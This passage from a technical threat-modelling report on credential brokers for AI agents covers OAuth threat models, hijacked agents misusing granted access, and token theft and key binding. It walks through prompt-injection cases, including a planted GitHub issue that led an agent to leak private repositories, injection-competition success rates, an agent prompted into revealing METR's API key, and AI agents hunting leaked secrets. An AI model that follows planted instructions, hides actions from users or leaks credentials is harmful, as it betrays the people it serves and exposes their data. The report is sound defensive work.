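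Lodderstedt and colleagues assume that the developer knows the target services' addresses and the necessary scopes in advance, and they exclude clients that must discover services at run time. This rules out many general-purpose agents, whose needs Hartman calls unpredictable. The operations agent fits the assumption better because it always uses the same four services. But it often works with no user present, and Lodderstedt and colleagues list no separate threats for the OAuth flow in which a program obtains a token for itself.

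The IETF's *Best Current Practice for OAuth 2.0 Security* updated this model in January 2025 and defined five attackers. The first can run websites and servers and lure users to them. The second also controls the network. The third and fourth can read messages that pass between the user's browser and the server that issues tokens. The fifth has obtained an access token, perhaps by compromising a target service. Attackers can combine these powers. Under the guidance, the website and network attackers are a minimum, and implementers should consider every attacker that might exist in their environment.

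Neither document deals with a broker that serves several applications. *Updates to OAuth 2.0 Security Best Current Practice* (Würtele, Hosseyni and colleagues, 2026), a draft from the IETF's OAuth working group, adds attacks involving such brokers. In one, a broker registers once with a service such as Slack and uses that registration for all its customers' applications. After a user consents to access for one application, a malicious application asks the same broker for access to that user's account. Slack issues a token without asking the user again, because the request comes from a broker the user has already approved.

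In another attack, a malicious tool on a shared platform steals the code that proves a user's consent to an honest service. The attacker then connects the victim's account at that service to their own identity on the platform. Neither attack requires breaking into the broker, which acts as a confused deputy because it fails to keep its customers' connections separate.

Würtele and colleagues state the conditions each attack needs, which makes it easier to decide whether an attack applies to a given broker. Applications that one organisation controls may share a registration and a single consent, so the shared-consent attack is mainly a concern for brokers that serve several organisations. Such a broker has to register each customer's applications separately or show its own consent screen for each customer. A company that runs a broker only for its own agents can simply note why the attack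 doesn't apply.

### General methods: STRIDE, MAESTRO and OWASP

STRIDE is a general method that came out of Microsoft. Its name lists six kinds of threat, and a team considers each kind for every component and connection in the diagram. For the connection between the operations agent and its broker, they might be:

- Spoofing: another program uses the agent's identity.
- Tampering: someone changes the scope in a request on its way to the broker.
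- Repudiation: nobody can establish which agent made a request.
- Information disclosure: an outsider reads a token.
- Denial of service: one agent sends so many requests that the others can't get credentials.
- Elevation of privilege: a request obtains more than the policy allows.

The method is good at finding mundane but serious omissions, such as the lack of denial of service among Dantuluri and Sundi's four threats. It is less likely to find a confused deputy. When the hijacked agent posts a false alert, the request carries the right identity, arrives unchanged, appears in the log and stays within the policy. A team could classify the attack as elevation of privilege, but would see no sign of it by examining that connection alone. To find it, the team has to follow the customer's text through the whole system.

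MAESTRO, a threat modeling method for AI agents that the Cloud Security Alliance published in 2025, divides a system into seven layers, from the underlying model and its data up to the environment in which agents interact. Working through the layers makes a team consider problems that a broker diagram omits, such as corrupted data or weak monitoring. But a broker has parts in several layers, so the team still needs the boundary-by-boundary analysis to separate, say, the policy decision point from the credential delivery point.

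OWASP, a non-profit that publishes widely used lists of software risks, has released several for AI. Dantuluri and Sundi cite its *Top 10 for Agentic Applications*, from December 2025, and its longer *Agentic AI Threats and Mitigations*, from February 2025. Such lists work best as a check on a finished draft. A team that starts with one may spend time on risks its system doesn't have, and a general list won't show that this company's broker holds an account that can create database logins.

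For a broker, the most useful order is to apply STRIDE to each boundary, then trace untrusted text from each source to each action, and finally compare the result with OWASP's lists.

### Exclusions and the claims they rule out

Every threat model leaves something out, and a clear list of exclusions tells readers which conclusions they can't draw:

| Threat model | Trusted or excluded | A claim it cannot support |
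|---|---|---|
| Hartman | No stated exclusions | That he left out a missing threat on purpose |
| Dantuluri and Sundi | The identity system, the token service and the points that enforce policy all work correctly; cryptography holds | That damage stays limited after a break-in at the broker |
| Ganesan | Administrator access on a developer's machine; physical attacks on secure hardware; a compromised identity provider; a person who knowingly approves harm | That only the right program can use a key once an attacker is administrator |
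| Parkinson and colleagues | The credential issuer is honest; no compromised identity provider; no misuse by those who set limits; no undeclared credentials or channels | That the limits cover a key the issuer doesn't know about |
| Lodderstedt and colleagues | Traffic between the authorization server and the target service; clients that discover services as they run | That an agent can safely connect to services its developer never considered |
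| IETF | An attacker who controls the endpoint that issues tokens | That tokens stay safe when the issuer is hostile |

The most important assumption here is that the broker is trustworthy, which excludes attackers who compromise it. Dantuluri and Sundi report that their broker rejected every forged token in their tests. The broker signs its tokens with a secret, so the result applies only to attackers who lack that secret. Anyone who breaks into the broker and takes it can make valid tokens. The experiment isn't at fault, since they state the assumption openly, but a vendor couldn't cite such a result as evidence that its product limits the damage from a break-in. Nor could it cite Parkinson and colleagues' guarantees, which hold whatever the model does, but only if the issuer is honest.

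To make claims about broker compromise, an author must drop the assumption and repeat the analysis. A manageable way to do this is to suppose that an attacker controls one trusted component at a time and check which goals still hold. For example, if the attacker controls the credential delivery point, limits on the agent no longer matter, because the attacker can use the stored credentials without the agent. The company may still be able to trace the attacker's actions, but only through records that AWS and the other services keep.

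For the operations agent, a reasonable set of adversaries draws on all of these models:

| Adversary | Can | Cannot |
|---|---|---|
| Author of text the agent reads | Control everything the model outputs | Run code on the agent's machine |
| Malicious code on the agent's machine | Read what the agent's user account can read, and make requests as the agent | Act as administrator |
| Holder of a copied token | Use the token from another machine | Produce the agent's private key |
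| Intruder in a target service | Read the tokens and data it receives, and choose what it returns | Reach the vault |
| Intruder in one part of the broker | Do whatever that part can do | Control the other parts |

The limits in the last column keep the adversaries distinct, so that a defence against one isn't credited with stopping another. Each limit is an assumption that could be false. For example, the row for malicious code would need to change if that code could gain administrator rights on the agent's machine.

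A threat model also needs an assumption about the people around the system. Parkinson and colleagues assume that owners mean well but make mistakes, which is more realistic than assuming that they always judge correctly. Ganesan excludes only a person who knowingly approves something harmful. He doesn't specify how carefully people read approval requests, so a threat model for a broker with human approval should include an honest approver who doesn't read them.

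### A template for a threat entry

Each entry should describe one adversary and one path. If two adversaries need different defences, they need separate entries. This example covers the false Slack alert:

| Field | What to record | Entry for the operations agent |
|---|---|---|
| Asset | What the attacker could obtain or damage | The on-call Slack channel, because engineers act on its messages |
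| Adversary | Who attacks, and with what access | A customer who can write text that the agent later reads, with no other access |
| Precondition | What must be true for the attack to work | The agent's database login can read customer-written text, and the proxy accepts free-form messages |
| Path | The route across trust boundaries | From the customer's comment through PostgreSQL, the language model and the proxy to Slack; the proxy forwards the message because the policy allows it |
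| Defence | Each measure and the component that enforces it | PostgreSQL denies this login access to customer-written fields; the proxy accepts only a fixed alert form with a service, a metric and a value |
| Residual risk | What the adversary can still do when the defences work | A customer may still influence a value in the health data, and so cause a false alert or hide a real problem |
| Test | A result that would show that a defence has failed | The login can read a customer-written field, or a message outside the fixed form reaches a test channel |

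Each defence should match a precondition. Here each removes one of the two preconditions, so either alone would block this path. The second still helps if someone later lets the login access a new table.

The tester should replace the language model with a script that sends forbidden messages to the proxy. If the tester instead planted a comment and the real model ignored it, the test would not show whether the proxy blocks such messages. Dantuluri and Sundi used a scripted agent in one of their tests for a similar reason, to examine the authorisation layer separately from the model's behaviour.

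A broker can refuse a message but can't make the agent send one, so the residual risk in this entry includes the agent failing to warn the engineers. The company therefore also needs an ordinary CloudWatch alarm, outside the broker, that notifies them directly when a critical metric crosses a threshold.

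## When a compromised agent misuses access it was granted

An agent that follows planted instructions can still pass every check the broker makes. It runs on the right machine, holds a valid workload identity and asks for access that its policy allows. When its token expires, it requests another. If the token is key-bound, the agent has the private key, because the broker issued the token to it. Expiry and key binding limit what an outsider can do with a copied token, but here the attacker acts through the agent and never needs to hold a credential.

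This misuse takes three forms:

- The agent performs a permitted action for the attacker. For example, a customer's comment leads the operations agent to post a false alert in the on-call channel.
- The agent requests more access than its task needs. While checking response times, it also asks for a login to the billing tables, which the policy allows because another task sometimes uses them.
- The agent combines permissions that look harmless separately. It may read customer records and it may open Jira tickets, so it can copy the records into a ticket that outside contractors can read.

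A broker can't treat every excessive request as a sign of attack, because agents also make them when no attacker is involved. Parkinson and colleagues cite a test of 11 agents in 544 scenarios, in which six chose a tool with more privilege than necessary in over 30% of cases. Blocking every such request would interrupt a lot of ordinary work.

Hartman covers combined permissions as threat TM-6 and rates it high, but only for an attacker who has compromised several agents. His main defence is a component that compares requests across agents and looks for suspicious patterns. The only residual risk he lists is the period when a new installation is still learning what is normal.

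TM-6 is too narrow. A single agent with access to four services can also combine permissions, and Hartman warns in his article on the operations agent that combined access can be dangerous even when each credential follows least privilege. Several agents can also combine permissions through their ordinary work. For example, the operations agent might copy a customer's record into a Jira ticket, and a second agent, which summarises tickets for a supplier, might pass the record on. If both agents do these jobs every day, their requests for credentials look normal even after the learning period.

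### Can the hijacked agent reach the other three services?

Hartman claims that an attacker who hijacks the agent while it reads CloudWatch cannot reach the other three services. But in his own account, the agent gets access to the database by going back to the broker and asking for it, and a hijacked agent can do the same.

The broker's answer depends on its approval rules. CB4A approves a request automatically if it is low-risk, authorised in advance and consistent with the agent's past behaviour, and Hartman expects this to take less than 10 milliseconds. The operations agent queries the database, opens a ticket and posts to Slack whenever it finds an anomaly, so an attacker who wants the same access produces a familiar sequence of requests. With the narrow permissions proposed earlier for this agent, the attacker would get:

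| Service | Access the broker approves automatically | What an attacker could do with it |
|---|---|---|
| CloudWatch | Reading metrics | Learn which systems are overloaded or failing |
| PostgreSQL | Reading the health tables | Collect any customer data those tables hold |
| Jira | Creating tickets in one project | Copy data into a ticket, or plant text for other agents to read |
| Slack | Posting to the on-call channel | Raise a false alert or mislead engineers during a real outage |

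An unusual number of requests might prompt a human review, although an attacker can shape requests to avoid one. The broker also can't see what the agent does with a database login, and the agent could use it to run hundreds of queries in 60 seconds.

Hartman's claim therefore needs to be narrower. With the broker, an attacker can do only what the policy approves automatically, rather than everything the four stored credentials permit, and only while controlling the agent. This is a large improvement if, for example, the stored Jira token can delete projects, but it makes no difference to actions the agent performs every day. Issuing credentials one at a time doesn't reduce the attacker's total access either, because the agent can request each in turn.

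None of CB4A's eleven threats covers misuse within scope, but watching for requests that don't fit the agent's task, as Hartman suggests, could detect some of it. He doesn't explain how the broker would know the task. The broker can't rely on the task reference and description in the request, because the agent supplies both.

A more reliable method would be to have the program that starts the agent register the task with the broker before the model reads any outside text. This would help with a coding agent that was asked to summarise one repository and then requests another, but it would help less with the operations agent, whose task legitimately covers all four services. CB4A's minimum version doesn't require this detection.

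### The GitHub MCP case

The best-known example of combined permissions is the 2025 GitHub case, one of the five incidents Ganesan lists. It was a demonstration by security researchers, with no real victim. Invariant Labs' *GitHub MCP Exploited* (2025) describes how Marco Milanta and Luca Beurer-Kellner set up a test account with several private repositories and a public one containing a Pacman game. The account's user had connected Claude Desktop, Anthropic's desktop application, to the account through GitHub's official MCP server.

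Anyone can open an issue in a public repository. The researchers opened one containing instructions for an agent in the Pacman repository. The user then asked Claude 4 Opus, a new model at the time, to look at the repository's open issues. The agent read the planted issue, followed its instructions to read the user's private repositories, and opened a pull request in the public repository that disclosed the user's private projects, salary and plan to move to South America.

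By default, Claude Desktop asks the user to confirm each tool call. But Invariant Labs notes that many users choose "Always Allow" and stop watching individual actions. Heise online's *Attack via GitHub MCP server* points out that the attack didn't need a bug in the MCP server, because the server was working with the user's own account access.

In *GitHub MCP Exploited*, Willison attributes the leak to what he calls the "lethal trifecta": access to private data, exposure to malicious instructions, and a way to send information out. The leak required all three. Reading a private repository and opening a public pull request are normal actions for a coding agent, so a broker that checked each call separately could have approved every step.

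The agent also had far more access than its task required. Parkinson and colleagues calculate that a classic GitHub token with full repository scope gives an agent about 40 tools, 16 of which can write, in every repository the user can reach. Summarising one repository's issues takes two read-only tools. They point out that a read-only token for that repository would have prevented the attack, but the user's next task might be to fix a build, which requires write access, and the one after might involve another repository.

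Ganesan judges that his own design would have contained the attack, because the agent can use only repositories that a person has approved in advance. His judgement is qualitative, and he has not built the system. The attack would still succeed if the agent's approved list included both the public and private repositories.

### How often prompt injection succeeds

The largest recent measurement comes from a public competition run by the AI security company Gray Swan. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) reports that 464 people made about 272,000 attempts to hijack agents built on 13 models. Each participant controlled one piece of text that the agent would read. In most scenarios, they had to make the agent perform a particular harmful action and hide it from the user in its final reply. About 3% of attempts succeeded overall,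 with rates ranging from 0.5% for Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% for Gemini 2.5 Pro.

The competition is a good test of misuse within scope because the harmful actions were related to the agent's existing task. In one scenario, an assistant was checking for urgent email, and the attacker had to make it mark a message about a contract deadline as read and omit it from the summary. A broker would have no reason to block the request to mark the message as read, because an email assistant needs that permission.

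Participants could see the conversation so far and knew exactly which action they had to cause. A customer who writes a comment in the operations agent's database would know much less. For this reason, Dziemian and colleagues treat their results as an upper bound on single-turn vulnerability, not an estimate of how often real attacks succeed. However, successful attacks against each model rose roughly in line with the number of attempts, so a customer who can write many comments has many chances to succeed.

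That competition took place in late 2025, and developers have released newer models since. In July 2026, Anthropic published results for Claude Opus 5 and several competitors on a newer set of 1,130 attacks, which it selected because they worked well across models. An attacker with 15 attempts succeeded 2.0% of the time against Opus 5, 16.5% against Meta's Muse Spark and 20.0% against OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. With one attempt, the figures were 0.2% for Opus 5 and 3.1% for Sol. Anthropic has an interest in this comparison, and it tested the other companies' models through public services that may have had extra safeguards.

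An attacker who retries can succeed even when the success rate per attempt is low. In Anthropic's coding tests, an automated attacker made 200 attempts in each of 40 scenarios. Only 0.56% of attempts against Opus 5 with extended thinking succeeded, but at least one succeeded in 13 of the 40 scenarios. Filters that inspected tool results before the model acted on them reduced the number of scenarios with a successful attack to four. In browser tests, attackers succeeded in 11 of 129 scenarios without safeguards and in none when the filters ran alongside a classifier that blocks dangerous tool calls.

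Cheaper or older models can do much worse. *INFUSE* (2026), a benchmark from October, found that attacks compromised an average of 19.6% of runs across models including GPT-4o-mini. The attacks also lowered GPT-4o-mini's score for completing the user's task from 77.5% to 62.6%.

A threat model should name the AI model it assumes and give the attack success rate for many attempts as well as for one. This can be difficult because developers don't all publish the same information. VentureBeat's *Anthropic’s browser agent got hijacked 31.5% of the time before safeguards engaged* notes that OpenAI's report on GPT-5.5 covered only known attacks on connectors, the links between the model and outside services. Gray Swan held further rounds of its competition in June, July and August 2026, according to the *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), so newer figures may be available when a company changes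 models.

### Limits on the content of a call

Even a 0.2% success rate is too high if one successful attack exposes every customer record, so the broker also has to limit what a hijacked agent can do. Every such limit will sometimes block legitimate work. None of the designs discussed here has a measured rate of failed tasks, so we can only describe the kinds of work they would block.

The simplest defence is to restrict the values an agent can use in a call, such as the Slack channel, the Jira project or the recipient of an email. Limiting the operations agent to the on-call channel prevents it from sending customer records to a channel that outsiders can read. To stop it from posting a false alert in the on-call channel, the broker must also restrict the message itself, for example with the fixed alert form described earlier.

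The agent's database queries don't pass through the proxy, so PostgreSQL has to enforce any limits on them. It can restrict the login to certain tables or columns, but it can't distinguish a permitted read made to diagnose a fault from one an attacker requested.

Unusual tasks are the most likely to fail. If engineers create a new Slack channel for a major outage, the agent can't post there until someone changes the policy. If a fault doesn't fit the alert form, the agent can't explain it. The form should therefore include a general option that names the affected service and asks an engineer to investigate.

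### Narrower authority for sub-agents

A sub-agent that inherits all of its parent's access gives an attacker another route to the same services. Ganesan's design requires authority to shrink with each delegation. A person signs a mandate that states which services and actions the parent agent may use and when its authority expires. The parent can give a sub-agent a mandate only if the person allowed this, and the new mandate can't add services or actions or outlast the original.

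The operations agent could use this to isolate its riskiest input. It would give a sub-agent a mandate to read the health tables and nothing else, and keep Jira and Slack for itself. A customer's comment might then hijack the sub-agent, but the sub-agent could not post anything. (Dantuluri and Sundi have measured how far a hijacked sub-agent can reach, which is relevant when rating this threat.)

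If a sub-agent returns its answer as free text, an attacker's instructions can reach the parent through that text, and the parent has the Slack access that the sub-agent lacks. The parent should therefore accept only a fixed set of fields, such as a service name, an error count and a time. Narrowing each sub-agent's permissions also doesn't stop two hijacked sub-agents from combining theirs, since each can hold only part of the parent's authority while the two together hold all of it.

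A task can fail under this scheme when a sub-agent needs a permission its parent didn't give it. If the parent has the permission, it can issue a wider mandate and the task only slows down. Otherwise, a person has to sign a new mandate, which may not happen until morning if the agent is working overnight.

### Rules on where data may flow

The GitHub attack succeeded because the agent could carry data from one repository to another. Invariant Labs proposes a rule to prevent this, which it enforces with its own product. Once an agent has used one repository in a session, any call that names a different repository fails. The rule would have stopped the attack when the agent first tried to open a private repository, and it does not rely on the model to reject the attacker's instructions.

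Invariant Labs claims that the rule maintains full functionality within authorised boundaries, but the rule blocks any task that legitimately needs two repositories, such as updating a library and the program that uses it. It also covers only GitHub calls, so an agent could read one private repository and post its contents to Slack without breaking the rule.

The rule from Parkinson and colleagues against combining untrusted input, sensitive data and an outgoing channel is more general, applying to any service, but it is also more restrictive. It would stop the operations agent from opening tickets after reading customers' data. Parkinson and colleagues acknowledge this kind of problem, giving the example of a developer who wants to move private code to a public repository. The move would require either the owner's approval for that particular use or a trusted step that cleans the data and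 passes it to a separate session.

The second option suits the operations agent. One session would read the database and produce a short record with fixed fields. A program with no language model would check the record and discard everything else. A second session, with no access to the database, would use the record to open the ticket and alert the engineers. A new session alone is not enough, because the problem returns if that session can read the same comments.

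This arrangement blocks the route from a customer's comment to a free-form Slack message. But the ticket can no longer quote the error message a customer reported, so an engineer has to look it up. Everyone must also trust the checking program, and a field that accepts arbitrary text would reopen the route.

### Access budgets

Under the access budget from Parkinson and colleagues, the price per minute of holding permissions beyond an agent's normal set, called the baseline, is

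*s* × (*h*₁*w*₁ + *h*₂*w*₂ + …)

where each *w* is the weight of one extra permission, *h* is a surcharge for repeated requests, and *s* rises as the session approaches a forbidden combination. With the rule against untrusted input, sensitive data and an outgoing channel, *s* is 1 when the session has none of these, 1.5 with one and 3 with two. The broker refuses the third at any price. The surcharge starts at 1 and grows with each recent request, including refused ones, but the effect of each request halves every 30 minutes in their example.

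Parkinson and colleagues illustrate the budget with a short simulation but do not test it experimentally. They chose the parameters to make the budget's behaviour visible, and they warn readers not to treat the output as an empirical result. The simulated coding agent has the 600-unit budget described earlier. Its user owns 48 private repositories, and the agent's baseline lets it read public issues, which already count as untrusted input.

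The legitimate task is to fix a failing build in a public repository. Reading the code has a weight of 1, so the agent is charged 1.5 units a minute. Writing has a weight of 3 and adds an outgoing channel, which raises *s* to 3, so the charge for holding both permissions is 12 units a minute before any surcharge. The agent reads for six minutes, then requests write access, finishes the fix in another six minutes and gives up both permissions. The total charge is 93 units. If the agent had requested both permissions at the start and held them for 20 minutes, the charge would have been 240 units.

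In the attack, the agent reads an issue containing instructions to collect the user's private code and publish it. It requests access to one private repository a minute. Access to the first uses 3.5 units of its budget a minute, and access to all eight it obtains uses 49.3. The remaining budget is too small for a ninth. The broker combines the ninth request with the next 21 and shows the owner a single request for 22 private repositories during a task meant to summarise issues. The budget runs out about 18 minutes after the first request, and the agent loses access to all eight.

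In this simulation, the rule against the forbidden combination stopped the leak by refusing a public pull request both while the agent had access to private code and after it had lost that access. The budget only limited how much the agent could read. The agent had access to each of the eight repositories for at least 11 minutes, which is ample time to copy them. If it had also had an outgoing channel that the broker didn't know about, the contents of all eight could have leaked.

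For the operations agent, the budget would matter only for unusual access, such as reading extra tables during an outage, because baseline permissions don't count against it. Planted text could also make the agent waste its budget on pointless requests, leaving too little for the tables it needs in a real outage. Parkinson and colleagues call this an availability attack and not a safety failure, but the difference is small for an agent whose purpose is to warn engineers.

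No one yet knows how many tasks would fail. Parkinson and colleagues propose comparing agents given no information about privilege, an instruction to prefer less of it, visible prices, or visible prices and an enforced budget. The comparison would measure completed tasks as well as excess access. A company can get a figure for its own agent sooner by replaying past incidents against the proposed rules and counting the tickets and alerts that the broker would have blocked.

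## Stolen tokens, their lifetime and their revocation

An attacker who copies the operations agent's token can use it without the agent, a threat Hartman lists as TM-3, token theft and replay. The damage depends on how long the token lasts, whether it works without a private key, and whether anyone can cancel it in time.

### Where a token can leak

The delivery model determines what a thief can find in each place:

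| Place | Proxying | Minting | Handing over |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent's memory | A token for the broker | A short-lived credential for the service | The long-lived credential |
| Model's context | The broker token, if the program includes it; the real credential, if a service repeats it in a response | The short-lived credential, if the program includes it or an error message shows it | The long-lived credential, in the same ways |
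| Logs | The broker token in the agent's logs; the real credential in the proxy's | The short-lived credential in the agent's or the service's logs | The long-lived credential, in the same logs |
| Files on the agent's machine | A saved broker token, and perhaps its private key | A saved short-lived credential | The long-lived credential in a settings file |

Proxying keeps the real credential away from the agent, but the proxy can leak it in two ways. The proxy adds the credential to each request, so if it logs complete requests, it also logs the credential. Some services repeat parts of a request in error messages, and if those parts include the credential, the proxy would pass it back to the agent. The proxy should therefore leave credentials out of its logs and remove them from responses.

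A credential in the model's context is hard to contain. The agent's program sends the context to the model provider with every call, and it may also save the conversation or pass parts of it to a sub-agent. An attacker who can talk to the agent can also ask it for the credential. METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI models, lost an API key when an attacker reached one of its agents and prompted it to reveal the key (METR, 2026).

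Files can leak credentials even on a machine that someone has tried to secure. Microsoft's *Securing CI/CD in an agentic world* describes a flaw in Anthropic's Claude Code GitHub Action, which runs a coding agent inside GitHub's automation service. The action could remove secrets from the environment of the agent's shell commands, but its file-reading tool had no such protection. Linux makes a process's environment variables readable as a file, so the tool could read the workflow's Anthropic API key. A threat model should therefore cover every tool that can read from the machine. GitGuardian, which sells software for detecting leaked secrets, also lists shell history and cloud configuration folders as places that hold credentials in plain text, though a broker can protect only the credentials it manages.

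### What a short lifetime buys

Suppose a token lasts for time *L*, someone steals it at a random moment during its life, and the thief needs time *t* to use it. The time left at the moment of theft is equally likely to be anything from zero to *L*, and the token still works if more than *t* is left. The probability of this is

max(0, 1 − *t*/*L*)

For several lifetimes and several thieves, the formula gives:

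| Token lifetime | Thief needs 5 minutes | Thief needs 30 seconds | Thief needs 2 seconds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60 minutes | 92% | 99% | Over 99% |
| 15 minutes | 67% | 97% | Over 99% |
| 10 minutes | 50% | 95% | Over 99% |
| 1 minute | 0% | 50% | 97% |

Shortening a token's lifetime makes theft much less likely to succeed only if the new lifetime is close to or below the time the thief needs to use the token. A one-minute token expires before a thief who takes five minutes can use it, but a script that copies the token at a random point in its lifetime and uses it two seconds later still succeeds 97% of the time.

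A short lifetime limits how long access lasts, even against a fast thief. The thief can use the token for an average of (*L* − *t*)²/2*L*, as long as *t* is less than *L*. This average includes thefts where the token expires before the thief uses it. With *t* at two seconds, it is about 30 minutes for a one-hour token and 28 seconds for a one-minute token. The shorter lifetime helps a lot if the thief is running up a bill or watching for new data, but little if one query returns everything the thief wants.

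Short-lived tokens also make a thief less likely to find a valid one, as long as the agent requests them only when it needs them. If the operations agent reads metrics every five minutes with a one-minute token, a valid token exists for only a fifth of the time. A thief who looks once, at a random moment, and needs two seconds to use the token has about a 19% chance of success. If the agent always holds a valid one-hour token, the chance is over 99%.

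The assumption of a random moment fits some leaks better than others. Malicious code that watches the agent's memory can copy each token as soon as it arrives, so the token works whenever *t* is less than *L*. A one-hour token found in yesterday's log has already expired. The threat model should therefore estimate *t* separately for each place in the table of leaks. A one-hour lifetime may be short enough to protect tokens in a log that people read days later, but no practical lifetime is short enough to protect them from malicious code on the agent's machine.

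The target service may also set a minimum lifetime. Temporary AWS keys last at least 15 minutes, but the broker can produce the 60-second credential in Hartman's example by attaching a policy that denies every request after a chosen time. GitHub's tokens for installed apps last an hour, though the broker can revoke one early. A threat model should record the lifetime that the service enforces, which may differ from the one in the broker's settings.

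### How quickly attackers use a leaked credential

The five-minute figure comes from a real intrusion, but the attacker stole an OAuth application secret, which lasts longer than a token. An application uses this secret to prove its identity and obtain access tokens. Microsoft's *Threat actors use agentic AI tooling to find and abuse exposed secrets* (2026), the primary report, describes attackers searching GitHub for such secrets with ARTEX, an open-source framework in which AI agents plan and carry out security tests. ARTEX's author published it in July 2026, and attackers began using it within weeks, according to Help Net Security's *ARTEX goes from pentesting tool to attacker staple in three months* (2026).

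Help Net Security's *AI agents now hunt leaked GitHub secrets faster than teams can revoke* (2026) describes an agent that began taking data from Azure Key Vault, Microsoft's cloud store for secrets, five minutes after it started searching GitHub. In that time, the agent found an application's secret and used it to sign in to Microsoft's identity service, Entra ID. It therefore used the secret less than five minutes after finding it. The five minutes don't include the time the secret had already been on GitHub.

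Infobae's *Una IA pasó de buscar claves expuestas a robar datos* (2026) notes that the five-minute figure comes from one case and is not an average. Accounts also differ on which tool was involved, though this matters less for a broker than the timing. Help Net Security names ARTEX, while Cybersecurity360's *Artex* says that Microsoft attributed this case only to agentic software in general.

A threat model should treat five minutes as slow. When some of the agent's requests to Key Vault failed because they used the wrong interface version, it corrected them in about 28 seconds without human help. In a separate test by GitGuardian, an ARTEX agent with no dedicated secret scanner examined a simulated repository containing nine planted credentials. It began looking for secrets within 6 to 13 seconds, even when its instructions didn't mention them, and found eight of the nine in every run where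 it investigated. The model refused to use the credentials, so the test didn't measure how long an attack would take.

Attackers can also automate the testing and use of the keys they find. Amazon reported a campaign from 3 October to 5 November 2026 in which ARTEX agents stole API keys from exposed AI applications. According to Cybernews' *AI agents stole API keys to bankroll a month of autonomous cybercrime*, the agents tested the keys and put the working ones in a shared pool, which paid for the language models that ran further thefts. A broker can use decoys to detect such testing. CB4A includes canary credentials, which no legitimate program uses, so any attempt to use one reveals a thief. A decoy in a settings file on the agent's machine could raise an alarm when a thief tests it.

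Short-lived access tokens would not have stopped the Azure attack, because the agent could have used the application secret to obtain new ones until someone revoked the secret. A stolen refresh token can be used the same way. To prevent this kind of theft, the broker has to keep secrets that can be used to obtain tokens away from the agent and out of source code. Deleting a secret from code doesn't help much, because the repository's history still contains it. In GitGuardian's test, the agent recovered an AWS key that a developer had removed in the next change.

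### Three weeks with METR's key

METR's stolen key shows the risk of a credential with no useful expiry. In March 2026 a researcher was running agents on a personal Amazon cloud machine, behind a Google login. A flaw in the application, which the researcher had built largely with AI-written code, silently turned the login off and left the machine open to the internet for several days. The machine held an API key for METR's account with a model developer. The key gave access only to public models.

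The attacker persuaded the agent to reveal the API key, added their own login key to the machine, and used the stolen API key for three weeks. METR estimates that the credits used would have been worth about $600,000, though the developer had granted them for free. METR believes the attacker did not access any sensitive information.

Nobody noticed the theft at first because METR's evaluations normally use models heavily and produce many strange errors. Its usage dashboard didn't show everyone the requests that the developer had rejected for exceeding rate limits. METR also wasn't paying for the credits, so it received no bill that would have revealed the problem, and it couldn't set a spending limit on that key.

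The theft averaged about $1,200 an hour, so a thief with only a copied one-hour token would have done far less damage. But this attacker also had a login to the machine. If the agent could request new tokens from a broker, the attacker could probably have requested them too, every hour for three weeks. In that case, a short token lifetime would have helped only if METR had also noticed the intrusion.

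A proxy could have done more, because it can count calls and enforce a limit that the provider doesn't offer. With a cap of $1,000 a day for this agent, three weeks of theft would have cost at most $21,000. The cap has to apply to each agent separately, since METR's total usage was large enough to hide the theft. METR has since added spending alerts where possible, started monitoring for unusual key use, and shortened the life of its credentials.

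### Binding a token to a key with DPoP

A lifetime limits when a stolen token works, while key binding limits who can use it. CB4A uses a method called DPoP, short for Demonstrating Proof of Possession, which the IETF published in 2023 as RFC 9449. It works as follows:

1. The agent creates a pair of keys. It keeps the private key and can show the public key to anyone.
2. When it asks for a token, the agent sends a short signed message called a proof, which contains the public key. The signature shows that the agent holds the matching private key.
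3. The issuer ties the token to a fingerprint of the public key, usually by writing the fingerprint into the token.
4. For each call, the agent signs a new proof. It contains the type of request, the address, the time, a unique identifier and a fingerprint of the token.
5. The service that receives the call checks the signature and confirms that the key matches the token. It also checks that the proof fits this request and is recent, and it can refuse an identifier it has already seen.

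A thief gains little even from a log that contains both the token and a proof, because the proof works only briefly, for one address and one type of request. The same checks stop an intruder in a target service from using the tokens and proofs that arrive there anywhere else.

DPoP has limits even when the private key is safe. The proof doesn't cover the body of a request, so an attacker who can alter traffic after decryption could change the text of a Jira ticket without invalidating the proof. An attacker who briefly controls the agent could also have it sign proofs with future times and use them later. Each proof is tied to a particular token and becomes useless when that token expires. A service can shorten this window by requiring each proof to include a random value that it supplied recently.

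### Mutual TLS

TLS, the protocol that encrypts web traffic, normally requires a certificate only from the server. In mutual TLS, the client also presents a certificate and proves that it holds the matching private key. RFC 8705, from 2020, uses mutual TLS to bind a token to the client's certificate. The issuer records a fingerprint of the certificate in the token, and the target service accepts the token only over a connection that uses the same certificate.

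Mutual TLS and DPoP differ in practice mainly in where the check happens. With mutual TLS, the agent proves possession of its key once per connection, so its code doesn't have to sign every request. But many companies decrypt traffic at a load balancer before it reaches the application, and the load balancer then has to pass the certificate's details along securely. With DPoP, the agent sends the proof with each request, so it passes through the load balancer unchanged, but the agent has to sign every call and the service has to check every proof.

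A CB4A agent already has a certificate from SPIRE, which makes mutual TLS convenient between the agent and the broker. But a token bound to that certificate stops working when the agent switches to a new certificate. This hardly matters for a token that lasts one minute, but an agent with a longer-lived token has to request another.

### Which services check for a key

Few of the services that agents use check either kind of proof, as Posta observed, and Slack, Jira and GitHub all accept plain bearer tokens. Hartman's table of minting methods also lists Microsoft Azure's tokens as bearer tokens. Support is more common among identity providers and in banking. Okta can require DPoP for calls to its management interface, and FAPI 2.0, a security profile for banks and other high-risk services, requires either DPoP or mutual TLS. The social network Bluesky requires DPoP from applications that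 connect through OAuth. Google Cloud lets administrators require a client certificate for many of its services.

AWS request signing gives part of the same protection. The agent signs each request with a temporary secret key and never sends that key to AWS, so someone who reads a request in a log can't make new ones. But the broker has to deliver the secret key to the agent, and anyone who copies the full set of temporary keys can use it on another machine. DPoP avoids this because the agent creates the private key itself and never has to send it anywhere.

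Where a service can't check for a key, the company may be able to restrict where the credential works. The broker can give the temporary AWS keys a policy that allows calls only from the company's network. Slack lets an app's owner list the network addresses that may use its tokens, so the stored Slack token can be limited to the broker's address. PostgreSQL can require a client certificate as well as a password. It should also check the name in the certificate, or another agent's certificate would work with the stolen password.

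A network restriction doesn't stop a thief who is already inside the network. It would block someone who finds the operations agent's AWS keys in a public repository, but not malicious code running on the agent's own machine.

### What defeats key binding

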